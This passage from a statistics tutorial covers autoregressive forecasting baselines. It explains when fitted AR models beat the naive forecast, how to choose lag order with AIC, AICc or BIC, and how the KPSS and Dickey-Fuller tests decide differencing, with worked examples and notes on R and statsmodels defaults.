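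For a series that follows an AR(1), the naive forecast has a squared error of $2\sigma^2/(1+\phi)$, which exceeds the minimum by $\sigma^2(1-\phi)/(1+\phi)$. An AR(1) with a constant has two coefficients and exceeds the minimum by 2σ²/N. The fitted model therefore overtakes the naive forecast when

$$N > \frac{2(1+\phi)}{1-\phi}$$

Replacing the 2 by k gives the break-even sample for a model with more lags than it needs:

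| Model, with constant | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 6 | 38 | 78 |
| AR(4) | 15 | 95 | 195 |
| AR(12) | 39 | 247 | 507 |

A monthly series with φ = 0.9 needs more than three years of data before an AR(1) can be expected to beat the naive forecast one step ahead, and more than 20 years before an AR(12) can. With normal errors, the break-even sample size is about the same for MAE. It is smaller at longer horizons, because the naive forecast's disadvantage grows faster than the estimation error. For an iterated AR(1) with φ = 0.9, a similar calculation gives about 33 observations at four steps and 24 at twelve.

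These figures are rough. The formula holds for large samples, so a break-even of 6 observations only indicates that very little data is enough. The formula also does not account for dependence between the estimation errors and the values the model uses as inputs, which arises because the forecaster normally estimates the weights and makes the forecast from the same series. *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes* cautions against assuming, without proof, that results for independent series carry over to this case.

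The approximation is worst near a unit root. Ing and Sin (2006), in *On prediction errors in regression models with nonstationary regressors*, show that estimating the single weight of a random walk adds 2σ²/N to the squared error, twice the usual amount. Hansen (2010), in *Averaging estimators for autoregressions with a near unit root*, finds a bigger gap for models that also estimate an intercept and a linear trend. Estimating these three coefficients adds about 3σ²/N far from a unit root and 7.3σ²/N at a unit root.

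Hansen also compared the freely estimated model with one that imposes a unit root, in effect a random walk with drift. The random walk is wrong whenever φ is below one, but it has fewer coefficients to estimate, and its error is smaller as long as N(1 − φ) is less than 8.5. With 100 observations, the random walk is more accurate for any φ above about 0.915, even though the series returns to its trend line. These figures are for accuracy within the sample, and Hansen's results for one-step forecasts follow a similar pattern.

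The break-even formula is therefore least accurate for persistent series, where it matters most. It puts the break-even point near N(1 − φ) = 4, where estimation still adds more forecast error than the formula allows for. The 38 observations it gives for φ = 0.9 are better read as a minimum.

Evidence from real data also favours setting the unit root in advance. *Generalized forecast averaging in autoregressions with a near unit root* (Kejriwal and Yu, 2021) cites a 1996 study in which Franses and Kleibergen preferred this approach for a well-known set of US economic series across various sample sizes and horizons. A forecaster can also avoid the choice by averaging the forecasts made with and without the imposed unit root. In Hansen's simulations, an average weighted by how well each model fits was more accurate than the freely estimated model throughout, and Kejriwal and Yu reduced the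 error further by estimating the trend more efficiently.

### Fitting an AR model to a trending series

An AR model can be a very weak baseline on a series that has no fixed mean, because its forecasts return to a fixed mean. Least squares also tends to underestimate a weight close to one. On a random walk with 100 observations, the estimate averages roughly 0.95. With that weight, the forecast 24 steps ahead is about 70% of the way from the last value back to the fitted mean. The naive forecast stays at the last value, which is the best possible forecast for a random walk.

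The problem is worse if the forecaster fits the model once and never updates it. Suppose a share index averaged 100 in the training period and has since risen to 150, and the fitted weight is 0.98. The AR model forecasts 149 for the next step but about 131 for 24 steps ahead. If the index stays at 150, the 24-step forecast misses by 19, while the naive forecast is exact. A new method can easily beat such a baseline at long horizons without having learned anything about the index.

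Even the short example series shows the problem. The Yule-Walker forecasts are 15.19 and 14.31, while the actual values were 16 and 18, so the MAE is 2.25, compared with 1.0 for the naive forecast. The least-squares forecasts, 17.14 and 17.26, have an MAE of 0.94. But their fitted mean is 3.79/0.214, or about 17.7, which is higher than any value in the training data, and these forecasts will never rise above it even if the series keeps climbing.

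Fitting the AR(1) to the period-to-period changes instead, and adding the forecast changes to the last value, gives forecasts of 16.95 and 18.45, with an MAE of 0.70. At long horizons, these forecasts rise by about 0.83 per step. A reader can check an AR baseline for an outdated mean by dividing c by one minus the sum of the weights and comparing the result with the latest observations. If the series has moved well away from that mean and shows no tendency to return, the forecaster should have differenced it first.

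## Choosing the autoregressive order by AIC

An AR model with too few lags misses part of the dependence in the series, and one with too many wastes data on estimating weights that are close to zero. In Marcellino, Stock and Watson's comparison, four lags were too few for prices and wages, and twelve were more than most other series needed. Forecasters seldom know in advance how many lags a series needs, so many use the training data to choose the number by Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973.

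### Why the best fit picks the wrong order

Adding a lag can never increase the residual variance (the average squared residual), because least squares can give the new lag a weight of zero. The largest model therefore fits the training data at least as well as any smaller one, even if the extra lags are useless.

The size of this effect depends on the number of coefficients k, counting the constant, and the number of rows N used to estimate them. If the model includes every lag that matters, its residual variance averages about σ²(1 − k/N), because the coefficients are partly fitted to the shocks in the training data. Its squared error on the next value averages about σ²(1 + k/N), as in the break-even calculation for AR models. For an AR(12) with a constant and 100 rows, these are 0.87σ² and 1.13σ², so the residual variance is about 23% lower than the expected squared error on the next value.

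Akaike's earlier score, the final prediction error (FPE), multiplies the residual variance $\hat\sigma^2$ by the ratio of the two expressions:

$$\text{FPE} = \hat\sigma^2\,\frac{N+k}{N-k}$$

### Deriving AIC

AIC extends the same idea from squared errors to any model that assigns probabilities to data. *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection* (Shibata, 1989) derives AIC starting from the Kullback-Leibler distance between the model and the truth. Let g be the true probability density of the data and f the density under the fitted model. The distance is the average of ln g(x) − ln f(x) over new data x from the true process. It is zero when the two densities are the same and positive otherwise. Since ln g(x) doesn't depend on the model, the model with the smallest distance is the one with the highest average ln f(x), which is its expected log-likelihood on new data.

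The forecaster can only compute the log-likelihood on the training data, $\ell(\hat\theta)$, which is too high as an estimate of the log-likelihood on new data for two reasons. First, the estimates $\hat\theta$ were chosen to fit the training data, so they fit it better than the best possible parameter values $\theta^*$ do. In large samples, twice this gain has a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, where $k$ is the number of estimated parameters, so the gain averages $k/2$. Second, the estimates do worse than $\theta^*$ on new data, and this loss also averages $k/2$. The training log-likelihood is therefore too high by about $k$ on average.

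Subtracting k and multiplying by −2, which is only a convention, gives

$$\text{AIC} = -2\,\ell(\hat\theta) + 2k$$

A lower score is better. With normal shocks, $-2\ell(\hat\theta)$ equals $N\ln\hat\sigma^2$ plus a term that is the same for every order. Every candidate has a constant and a shock variance to estimate, so the penalties differ only in the number of lags $p$. The score therefore reduces to $N\ln\hat\sigma^2 + 2p$. FPE nearly always picks the same order, because $N\ln\text{FPE}$ is approximately $N\ln\hat\sigma^2 + 2k$.

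Other scores use a different penalty:

| Score | Formula for an AR(p) with a constant | Penalty for one more lag at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | $N\ln\hat\sigma^2 + 2p$ | 2 |
| AICc | AIC + $2(p+2)(p+3)/(N-p-3)$ | about 2.2 |
| Hannan-Quinn | $N\ln\hat\sigma^2 + 2p\ln\ln N$ | 3.1 |
| BIC | $N\ln\hat\sigma^2 + p\ln N$ | 4.6 |

AICc corrects AIC for small samples. The formula here is the one in *Model Selection Techniques* (2018), with the constant counted as a coefficient. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, is also called the Schwarz criterion.

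### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster fits orders 0 to 3 to the same 100 target values and gets residual variances of 2.00, 1.20, 1.16 and 1.15.

| p | Residual variance | AIC | AICc | BIC | FPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 2.040 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 20.2 | 20.5 | 22.8 | 1.249 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 18.8 | 19.3 | 24.1 | 1.232 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 27.8 | 1.246 |

AIC, AICc and FPE are lowest with two lags, and BIC is lowest with one. The second lag reduces the residual variance by 3.3%. With 100 rows, adding a lag lowers AIC if it reduces the variance by more than 2.0%, and lowers BIC if it reduces the variance by more than 4.5%.

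The required reduction is larger in a shorter sample, at 7.7% for 25 rows. With the same variances, the AIC values for zero to three lags are then 17.3, 6.6, 7.7 and 9.5, so AIC selects one lag.

The same disagreement occurs with real data. In *Vector Autoregression (VAR) of Longitudinal Sleep and Self-report Mood Data* (2025), which models several daily series jointly, AIC and FPE were lowest at two lags, while BIC and Hannan-Quinn were lowest at one. The per-observation AIC was nearly the same for two lags (−0.0355) and three (−0.0342). The researchers chose two based on what they already knew about sleep and mood.

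### The procedure

To build an AR baseline with AIC, a forecaster who has T training observations can follow these steps:

1. Choose a maximum lag P.
2. Set aside the first P observations as inputs only, so that every order has the same N = T − P target values.
3. Fit every order from 0 to P, with a constant, and compute AIC for each.
4. Pick the order with the lowest score. If that order is P itself, raise P and start again.
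5. Refit the chosen order using every row available to it.
6. Check that the residuals look like white noise.
7. At the next forecast origin, repeat all of this with the data available by then.

The forecaster should difference a nonstationary series before using AIC to choose the autoregressive order, because AIC can't choose the amount of differencing. Differencing changes the data, and AIC values for different data aren't comparable.

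Two rules of thumb for the maximum lag are common. The `ar` function in R uses the smaller of T − 1 and 10 log₁₀ T, capped at 12 for maximum likelihood estimation, according to R Documentation's *Fit Autoregressive Models to Time Series*. An older function in the Python library statsmodels used 12(T/100)^¼.

| Observations | 10 log₁₀ T, rounded down | 12(T/100)^¼, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 9 |
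| 100 | 20 | 12 |
| 500 | 26 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 21 |

Seasonality also affects the choice of maximum lag. An example script for the library, Debian's *autoregressions.py*, uses 13 lags for monthly data. A model that multiplies a one-month effect by a twelve-month effect has a term at lag 13, which a maximum of 12 would leave out.

The software defaults differ in other ways too. According to the statsmodels documentation, its current function, `ar_select_order`, has no default maximum lag and chooses the order by BIC unless the user requests AIC, which is R's default. R Documentation also calls R's order selection "problematic" for most estimation methods, because it treats the variance estimate as a maximum-likelihood one when only one of the methods produces that. A paper that reports an AR baseline should therefore name the software, the score, the maximum lag and the estimation method.

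The statsmodels function can also search for individual lags instead of including every lag up to p. On the yearly sunspot numbers, the usual search picks lags 1 to 9, and the wider search picks only 1, 2 and 9. With a maximum of 13 lags, the wider search compares 8,192 models, so some will score well by luck.

In the residual check, about 95% of the residual autocorrelations should lie within ±2/√N of zero. The Ljung-Box test combines several of these autocorrelations into one statistic. In a monthly series, a large autocorrelation at lag 12 usually means that the maximum lag was too short or the series needs a seasonal term.

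Choosing p once on the whole series, including the held-out values, would leak future information into the baseline. Repeating the selection at each forecast origin avoids this and takes little computing time.

### Fitting every order to the same observations

An AR(1) has T − 1 usable target values, and an AR(12) has only T − 12. Comparing AIC values across orders can be badly misleading if the forecaster fits each order to all its usable rows.

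When software reports the full log-likelihood, as it usually does, each target value adds about $1 + \ln(2\pi\sigma^2)$ to $-2\ell$. This is 2.84 for a standardised series with a shock variance of 1. Each extra lag removes one target value, which lowers $-2\ell$ by 2.84, more than the penalty of 2 for the extra parameter. AIC then favours the longest model even if no lag helps prediction. Measuring the series in different units changes $\sigma^2$ and can reverse the result. At a shock variance of 0.01, each lost target value raises $-2\ell$ by 1.77, so AIC is biased towards short models.

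Dividing the score by the number of rows removes most of this distortion, but models of different orders still use different data. If one of the first few observations is an outlier, a longer model may look better only because that observation is no longer one of its targets.

Ng and Perron (2005), in *A Note on the Selection of Time Series Models*, compared ten ways of computing AIC and BIC. The versions differed in whether the number of observations stayed fixed across orders, whether the variance estimate had a degrees-of-freedom adjustment, and which sample size the penalty used. In their simulations, these choices affected the selected orders in finite samples. The most precise versions held the estimation sample fixed, and Ng and Perron argue on theoretical grounds that a valid comparison requires this.

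Adjusting for degrees of freedom, by dividing the sum of squared residuals by N − p − 1 instead of N, raises the effective AIC penalty from 2 to about 3 per lag. Two researchers who both report "AIC" can therefore choose different orders from the same data.

statsmodels handles the sample correctly in `ar_select_order`, which scores all orders on the same rows and then refits the chosen one. But a user who fits several AR models one by one gets a different sample for each order by default. The `hold_back` setting, which excludes a chosen number of initial observations, fixes this.

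### Short series and the corrected criterion

The derivation of AIC assumes that N is much larger than the number of parameters. In a short series, the in-sample log-likelihood overstates the expected out-of-sample log-likelihood by more than one per parameter, so AIC's penalty is too small and it picks too many lags.

In an extreme case, AIC can select far too many lags. Suppose a series of 30 observations is white noise with variance 1. With R's default maximum lag of 14, a least-squares comparison on a common sample has 16 target values. An AR(14) with a constant has 15 coefficients, so its residual variance averages about 1/16. Its AIC is then about 16 ln(1/16) + 28, or −16.4, compared with about −1.0 for order 0, so AIC would usually choose 14 useless lags. R's default estimation method, Yule-Walker, is less vulnerable because it doesn't lose rows as the order grows.

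AICc is AIC plus a correction that is negligible in long series and large in short ones. *A Corrected Akaike Information Criterion for Vector Autoregressive Model Selection* (Hurvich and Tsai, 1993) derives it for models of several series at once, and shows that it is an approximately unbiased estimate of the expected Kullback-Leibler distance and gives better order choices than AIC in small samples. In the white-noise case, an AR(12) would have a correction of 420, which rules it out. Orders of N − 3 or more need excluding by hand, because the denominator of the correction is then zero or negative.

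The example series of eight values is too short for either score to be reliable. With a maximum lag of 2, there are six target values. AIC is 8.1, 5.3 and 2.5 for orders 0, 1 and 2, and AICc is 12.1, 17.3 and 42.5. AIC selects order 2, which forecasts 16.84 and 18.29 with an MAE of 0.56. AICc selects order 0, which forecasts the historical mean and has an MAE of 3.5. AICc's heavy penalty for fitting four parameters to six target values is reasonable, but neither score accounts for the series' upward trend, which makes the mean a poor forecast.

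Liew's simulations in *Performances of Various Order Selection Criteria for Autoregressive Process* also favour AICc in short series. With 30 observations, AICc found the correct order in 46.7% of cases on average, AIC in 45.9% and BIC in 42.9%. From 240 observations upwards, Hannan-Quinn did best. These results deserve some caution, because Liew only required the sum of the weights to lie between −1 and 1, which doesn't guarantee a stationary series. For example, weights of −0.8 and 0.7 meet this condition but produce a series that grows without limit.

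### AIC or BIC for forecasting

AIC and BIC have different theoretical justifications, which depend on whether a true order exists. If the series follows an AR model of finite order, BIC is consistent, meaning that its probability of selecting the true order approaches 1 as the series gets longer. AIC is not consistent. If the candidate orders include one unnecessary lag, AIC selects it about 16% of the time, even in very long series. If they include many, Shibata's (1976) limiting distribution implies that AIC selects too high an order about 29% of the time.

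The case for AIC assumes that the true order is infinite, so that every AR model is an approximation. Shibata (1980), in *Asymptotically Efficient Selection of the Order of the Model for Estimating Parameters*, derived a lower bound on the squared forecast error of any method that chooses the order from the data, and showed that a score equivalent to AIC in long series attains the bound in the limit. *Bridging AIC and BIC* (2015) notes that BIC lacks this property. Shibata's result is for forecasts of an independent copy of the series, whereas forecasters in practice predict the future of the series they trained on. *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes* proves that the result also holds in that case, provided the maximum lag grows more slowly than the square root of the sample size. R's default maximum lag is above that square root until the series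 has about 860 observations, though a limit theorem doesn't determine how many lags are too many in a given sample.

Infinite-order series are not exotic. Any series with a moving-average component has one. Suppose each value is the current shock plus 0.8 times the previous shock. The best AR forecast then uses all past values, with weights that shrink by a fifth at each step. With 100 rows, the estimation error and the error from leaving out lags give these approximate totals:

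| Order | Excess squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 4 | 8.3% |
| 6 | 7.7% |
| 8 | 8.7% |
| 12 | 12% |

The best order here is 6, rising to 8 with 400 rows and 10 with 1,000. No order is correct for this series, so consistency doesn't apply. Based on average figures, AIC would choose 5 or 6 lags and BIC would choose 3, where the excess is 10.3%. MAE differs by only about 1% between 3 and 6 lags.

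The penalty of 2 also has a direct justification for forecasting. Let δ be the true weight of a model's last lag divided by the standard error of its estimate. Leaving the lag out adds δ²σ²/N to the squared forecast error, and estimating its weight adds σ²/N, so the lag is worth including when δ² is above 1. The forecaster doesn't know δ², but the squared t-statistic of the estimated weight averages δ² + 1. The natural cutoff for the squared t-statistic is therefore 2, which is very nearly AIC's rule. BIC's cutoff is ln N, so it leaves out some lags that would have improved the forecast.

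With 100 rows and one lag in doubt, the large-sample formulas give the following increases in squared error, as a percentage of σ²:

| True weight, in standard errors | AIC | BIC | Always include | Never include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 16.0 |

BIC does better than AIC when the lag is useless and worse when it has a modest effect. The gap is about one percentage point or less, and about half that for MAE.

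In *Model Selection by Sequentially Normalized Least Squares*, Rissanen, Roos and Myllymäki drew 1,000 stable AR models for each combination of order (1 to 10) and sample size, and used AIC, BIC and three other criteria to choose among orders up to 15. BIC selected the correct order most often when the true order was 1 or 2, and AIC did best in the smallest samples when it was 5 or more. They then used each chosen model to forecast a new value, and the squared errors differed extremely little between criteria.

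Shibata's argument is more relevant to forecasting, because a forecaster wants accurate forecasts rather than the correct order for its own sake. But in ordinary conditions, a baseline that uses BIC is still acceptable. A poor maximum lag or inconsistent samples can harm the baseline much more than the choice between AIC and BIC.

Some methods try to combine the advantages of AIC and BIC. *Accumulated prediction errors, information criteria and optimal forecasting for autoregressive time series* (2007) proposes a two-stage procedure that applies a BIC-like score to part of the data and then to all of it. If the chosen order keeps changing, the true order is probably infinite and the procedure uses AIC. Otherwise it keeps the BIC-like choice. Baselines are meant to be simple, and few forecast comparisons use such hybrids.

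AIC is also designed for one-step forecasts. A forecaster who fits a direct regression for each horizon can choose each regression's order separately. Bhansali extends Shibata's efficiency result to this case in *Asymptotically Efficient Autoregressive Model*.

### Cross-validation and averaging

Cross-validation estimates the forecast error without a penalty formula. The leave-one-out version removes each row in turn, fits the model to the others and scores the prediction for the missing row. Shibata shows that, for independent observations, leave-one-out cross-validation is equivalent to AIC in large samples when the model family contains the true model. It takes more computation than AIC and usually selects the same order.

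Rolling-origin evaluation within the training data suits time series better, since each fit uses only the past. If it starts near the beginning of the series and scores one-step squared errors, it behaves more like BIC. A useless lag adds about σ²/t to the squared error at an origin with t observations, and these increases sum to about σ² ln N over the series, which corresponds to BIC's penalty. Starting later reduces the penalty. The main advantage of rolling evaluation is that the forecaster can score MAE at the horizon that matters. Its main drawback is noise, because a few dozen errors are often too few to separate neighbouring orders.

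*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a 2017 study by Hirano and Wright that compared choosing a model by AIC, choosing it by recursive forecast accuracy, and splitting the sample to choose the model on one part and estimate its weights on the other. Splitting avoids using the same data twice but leaves less data for each task. Hirano and Wright suggest adding bagging, which repeats the selection on many random resamples of the data and averages the resulting forecasts.

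A simpler option is to average the forecasts over orders, giving each order a weight proportional to exp(−AIC/2). In the worked example with 100 rows, one lag gets 24% of the weight, two lags 48% and three lags 27%, and order 0 gets practically none. If a new observation narrowly shifts the lowest AIC from two lags to three, the averaged forecast changes only slightly, whereas the forecast from the single best order jumps. Averaging is a different baseline from "AR with order chosen by AIC", and a paper should say which one it used.

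### When a Gaussian score meets MAE

The usual AIC formula assumes normal shocks, so it uses squared errors, while many comparisons use MAE. With normal shocks, squared error and MAE rank the orders the same way, because MAE is proportional to the standard deviation of the error. The same holds for any other error distribution whose shape doesn't change with the order.

Heavy tails alone don't invalidate the theory either. *Asymptotic efficiency of the order selection of a nongaussian AR process* (1997) shows that AIC-like scores are efficient for infinite-order series with non-normal shocks. But that result is for large samples, and in a sample of ordinary length a single outlier can determine which order is selected.

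Suppose 99 residuals have a variance of 1 and the hundredth is 20. The squared residuals add up to 499, of which the outlier accounts for 400. If an extra lag happens to reduce the outlier's residual from 20 to 19 and changes nothing else, AIC falls by about 6, which clearly favors adding the lag, although the mean absolute residual falls by only about 1%. The outlier can also hide a useful lag. A lag that reduces the variance of the other 99 residuals by 6% would lower AIC by about 4 without the outlier, but with it AIC rises by about 0.8, so the lag is left out.

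A forecaster who expects such outliers can fit the weights by minimising absolute errors and use the matching likelihood, which assumes that shocks follow a Laplace distribution. The score is then

$$\text{AIC} = 2N\ln(\text{mean absolute residual}) + 2p$$

In the example with the hidden lag, the outlier accounts for 20 units out of about 99 in this version, instead of 400 out of 499, so the other residuals influence the choice much more. Selecting the order by rolling-origin MAE has a similar effect and works for any horizon. When shocks are skewed, the best forecast for squared error differs from the best one for MAE, and no choice of order can remove that difference.

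## Deciding how often to difference with the KPSS test

The forecaster has to decide how many times to difference the series, a number written d, before using AIC to choose the number of lags. They can't use AIC to choose d, because differencing changes the data and removes one observation. As with AR models fitted to different numbers of rows, the comparison would then depend on the units of measurement. Recording a share price in pence instead of pounds shifts the difference in AIC by 9.2 in favour of differencing.

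A forecaster can remove this distortion by scoring both models on the same target values, since a forecast of the next change is also a forecast of the next level. But AIC's penalty is still wrong for the comparison. The penalty of 2 per parameter is based on the assumption that a useless parameter raises twice the log-likelihood by 1 on average. On a random walk, estimating the weight on the last value instead of fixing it at one raises twice the log-likelihood by about 3 on average. AIC would therefore be lower for an AR(1) than for a random walk with drift in more than half of all random walks. *Practical Unit-Root Analysis Using Information Criteria* (Fukuda, 2007) proposed a method for detecting unit roots with information criteria that usually did about as well as conventional tests in simulations. R's automatic ARIMA function takes the more common approach of choosing d with a statistical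 test, by default the KPSS test, before comparing AIC-type scores.

### The KPSS statistic

The initials stand for Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, who published the test in 1992. It treats the series as a random walk plus stationary noise:

$$y_t = r_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad r_t = r_{t-1} + u_t$$

The null hypothesis is that the steps $u_t$ have zero variance, so that $r_t$ is constant and the series is stationary around it. The test rejects this hypothesis only if the data contradict it strongly enough. The calculation has four steps.

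1. Subtract the mean from every value to get the residuals $e_t$.
2. Add the residuals up from the start of the series to get the partial sums $S_t = e_1 + \dots + e_t$.
3. Choose a number of lags L and estimate the long-run variance:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t^2 + \frac{2}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{L}\left(1-\frac{s}{L+1}\right)\sum_{t=s+1}^{T} e_t e_{t-s}$$

4. Divide the partial sums, squared and added up, by $T^2$ and by this variance:

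$$\text{KPSS} = \frac{1}{T^2 s^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t^2$$

In a stationary series, positive and negative residuals soon cancel, so the partial sums stay fairly small and the statistic averages about 1/6 in long samples. A random walk spends long stretches on one side of its average. The partial sums build up during those stretches, and the statistic tends to grow with the length of the series. Only large values count against stationarity:

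| Significance level | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical value | 0.347 | 0.463 | 0.574 | 0.739 |

A long stationary series exceeds 0.463 only 5% of the time, provided that $s^2$ is accurate.

Step 3 is necessary because neighbouring values of a stationary series are usually correlated. Their partial sums then vary more than those of white noise, so the ordinary variance V is too small to scale them by. For an AR(1) with weight φ, the long-run variance is V(1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is 3V at φ = 0.5 and 12.3V at φ = 0.85. The Bartlett weights in the formula fall linearly towards zero (2/3 and 1/3 when L = 2) and ensure that the estimate can't be negative.

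If L is too small, the estimate misses much of the long-run variance and the test rejects stationary series. If L is large, the test often fails to detect a random walk, because the residuals of a random walk are so strongly correlated that $s^2$ grows roughly in proportion to L + 1. Kagalwala (2022), in *kpsstest*, shows this with 92 quarters of the logarithm of West German consumption. The statistic is 9.26 with no lags and 4.70, 3.17, 2.40 and 1.94 with one to four, close to 9.26 divided by 2, 3, 4 and 5. With 11 lags it is 0.876. All these values are above 0.463, so the number of lags doesn't change the decision here, but it easily could in a closer case.

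Two common rules set L to the whole-number part of $4(T/100)^{1/4}$ or $12(T/100)^{1/4}$. Kwiatkowski and colleagues took both from the economist William Schwert. R's `ndiffs` function uses the whole-number part of $3\sqrt{T}/13$, which gives a smaller L at the usual sample sizes.

| Observations | `ndiffs` | Schwert, short | Schwert, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
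| 250 | 3 | 5 | 15 |

Two programs can therefore both use "the KPSS test at the 5% level" and reach different values of d.

### The procedure in R

The source code of `ndiffs`, in Hyndman, Razbash and O'Hara-Wild's *Number of differences required for a stationary series*, shows how R turns the test into a choice of d:

1. Drop any missing values. If the remaining values are all the same, return d = 0.
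2. Compute the KPSS statistic around a constant mean, with the lag rule above.
3. If the statistic is 0.463 or less, stop and return the current d.
4. Otherwise difference the series, add one to d and test the changes in the same way, with L recalculated for the shorter series.
5. Stop in any case at d = 2, or earlier if the changes are constant.

A seasonal series may also need seasonal differencing, which has a separate test.

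The code drops missing values and closes the gaps, so it treats a change across a missing month as an ordinary one-month change. It accepts significance levels between 1% and 10% and estimates the p-value by interpolating between the four critical values, so the p-value is never below 1%. Because the code differences only when the p-value is below the chosen level, setting the level to 1% gives d = 0 for every series, however strongly it trends.

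As with the lag order, the forecaster should choose d again at each forecast origin, from the data available by then.

### The example series

The example series has eight values, so the lag rule gives L = 0 and the long-run variance is the ordinary variance. The mean is 13.5.

| Value | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 15 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | −3.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
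| Partial sum | −3.5 | −5 | −7.5 | −8 | −7.5 | −5 | −3.5 | 0 |

The squared partial sums add up to 251 and the squared residuals to 42, so $s^2$ is 42/8, or 5.25. The statistic is

$$\frac{251}{64 \times 5.25} = \frac{251}{336} \approx 0.747$$

This is above 0.463, so the procedure differences the series. The seven changes are 2, −1, 2, 1, 2, −1 and 2, with a mean of 1. The partial sums of their deviations from the mean are 1, −1, 0, 0, 1, −1 and 0. The squares of these sums add up to 4, and the squared deviations add up to 12. The statistic for the changes is 4/84, or 0.048, so the procedure stops at d = 1.

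The result depends on testing for stationarity around a constant mean. The test also has a trend version, which uses the residuals from a fitted straight line and has a 5% critical value of about 0.146. On the example series, the trend statistic is 0.047, which is below the critical value, so this version does not call for differencing. The fitted line forecasts 17.8 and 18.7 for the two held-out values, with an MAE of 1.26. The MAE is 1.5 for the drift forecast, which amounts to differencing once, and 1.0 for the naive forecast.

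Kagalwala finds the same disagreement in the logarithm of West German investment, using a variant of the test that chooses L from the data. Around a constant mean, the statistic is 2.337, far above the 5% critical value of 0.452. Around a trend line, it is 0.107, below the critical value of 0.146. Kagalwala recommends plotting the series before choosing a version. Automatic procedures that use only the constant-mean version will nearly always difference a series with a clear trend, even if it returns to its trend line after every shock.

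### The Dickey-Fuller test

The older Dickey-Fuller test takes a unit root as its null hypothesis. It regresses each change on the previous level:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = c + \gamma\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

For an AR(1), γ equals φ − 1. A unit root means γ is zero, and a negative γ means the series tends to return to its mean. The forecaster divides the estimate of γ by its standard error and rejects a unit root if the result is below the critical value. In large samples the 5% critical value is about −2.86, much lower than the usual −1.64, because least squares tends to underestimate φ when the true value is one. The augmented version adds past changes to the regression to account for remaining correlation.

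For the example series, the Dickey-Fuller estimate of γ is −0.214 with a standard error of 0.277. The ratio is −0.77, so the test does not reject a unit root and the forecaster differences the series. For the differenced series, the ratio is −5.3 and the test rejects a unit root. The Dickey-Fuller test therefore also gives d = 1.

The KPSS and Dickey-Fuller tests often disagree when the data are uninformative, since each then fails to reject its own null hypothesis. This problem led Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt (1991) to propose their test in *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity*. Researchers had concluded that most economic series contain a unit root because they couldn't reject one, but the data might have been too uninformative to tell. A forecaster with such a series chooses d = 0 using the KPSS test and at least one difference using the Dickey-Fuller test.

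*Unit root tests and ARIMA models* (2014), a post on Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, answers a reader whose unit root tests disagreed. The KPSS test chose no differencing for the reader's series and the augmented Dickey-Fuller test chose d = 2, which led to completely different ARIMA models. Hyndman replied that the KPSS test will often select fewer differences. This is generally true of short series, but on longer, persistent series the KPSS test can select more.

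### How often each test gets it right

Amano and van Norden (1992), in *Unit-Root Tests and the Burden of Proof*, measured this by simulation. They generated 10,000 series for each setting, with 50, 100 or 200 observations, and applied the KPSS test at the 5% level with several fixed lags. Some series were stationary, with an AR coefficient of 0.85, and the others were random walks. The table gives the percentage of series for which the test rejected stationarity, which would lead a forecaster to difference.

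| L | AR 0.85, T = 50 | T = 100 | T = 200 | Random walk, T = 50 | T = 100 | T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 88 | 91 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 59 | 67 | 70 | 87 | 96 | 100 |
| 2 | 45 | 52 | 55 | 78 | 92 | 98 |
| 4 | 29 | 33 | 37 | 65 | 82 | 95 |
| 8 | 13 | 19 | 20 | 46 | 68 | 85 |

An accurate 5% test would have 5 throughout the three columns for stationary series, but every entry is higher. With the lag that `ndiffs` would use, L = 1 for 50 observations and L = 2 for 100, the test leads to differencing more than half of the stationary series. This happens because the test underestimates the long-run variance. At φ = 0.85 that variance is 12.3V, but two Bartlett-weighted lags capture only about 2.6V, so the statistic is nearly five times too large in long samples. Adding lags helps, but with eight lags and 50 observations the test fails to detect more than half of the random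 walks.

For a fixed L, the error rate on stationary series rises with series length. The lag in `ndiffs` also grows with length, but slowly. At 1,000 observations it is 7, and the large-sample theory implies that `ndiffs` would still difference about a quarter of these series.

Amano and van Norden also ran an augmented Dickey-Fuller test with four past changes. The next table compares the percentage of series that would be differenced under each test. At 200 observations `ndiffs` uses three lags, which they did not simulate, so the table gives the KPSS percentage as a range between their results for two and four lags.

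| Series | T | KPSS, lag as in `ndiffs` | Dickey-Fuller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR 0.85 | 50 | 59 | 89 |
| AR 0.85 | 100 | 52 | 64 |
| AR 0.85 | 200 | 37–55 | 9 |
| Random walk | 50 | 87 | 95 |
| Random walk | 100 | 92 | 95 |
| Random walk | 200 | 95–98 | 95 |

With 50 observations, the Dickey-Fuller test hardly separates stationary from non-stationary series and leads to differencing nearly all of them. The KPSS test separates them somewhat better. With 200 observations, the Dickey-Fuller test is clearly better because it classifies most of the stationary series as stationary, while the KPSS test still leads to differencing around half of them.

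Another type is a unit-root series in which 80% of each shock reverses at the next step, leaving a slowly moving level under a lot of noise. `ndiffs` also offers the Phillips-Perron test, a relative of the Dickey-Fuller test. The version that Amano and van Norden used wrongly rejected the unit root in at least 98% of these series. At 100 observations, the augmented Dickey-Fuller test would have led to differencing 72% of them, and the KPSS test with two lags 79%.

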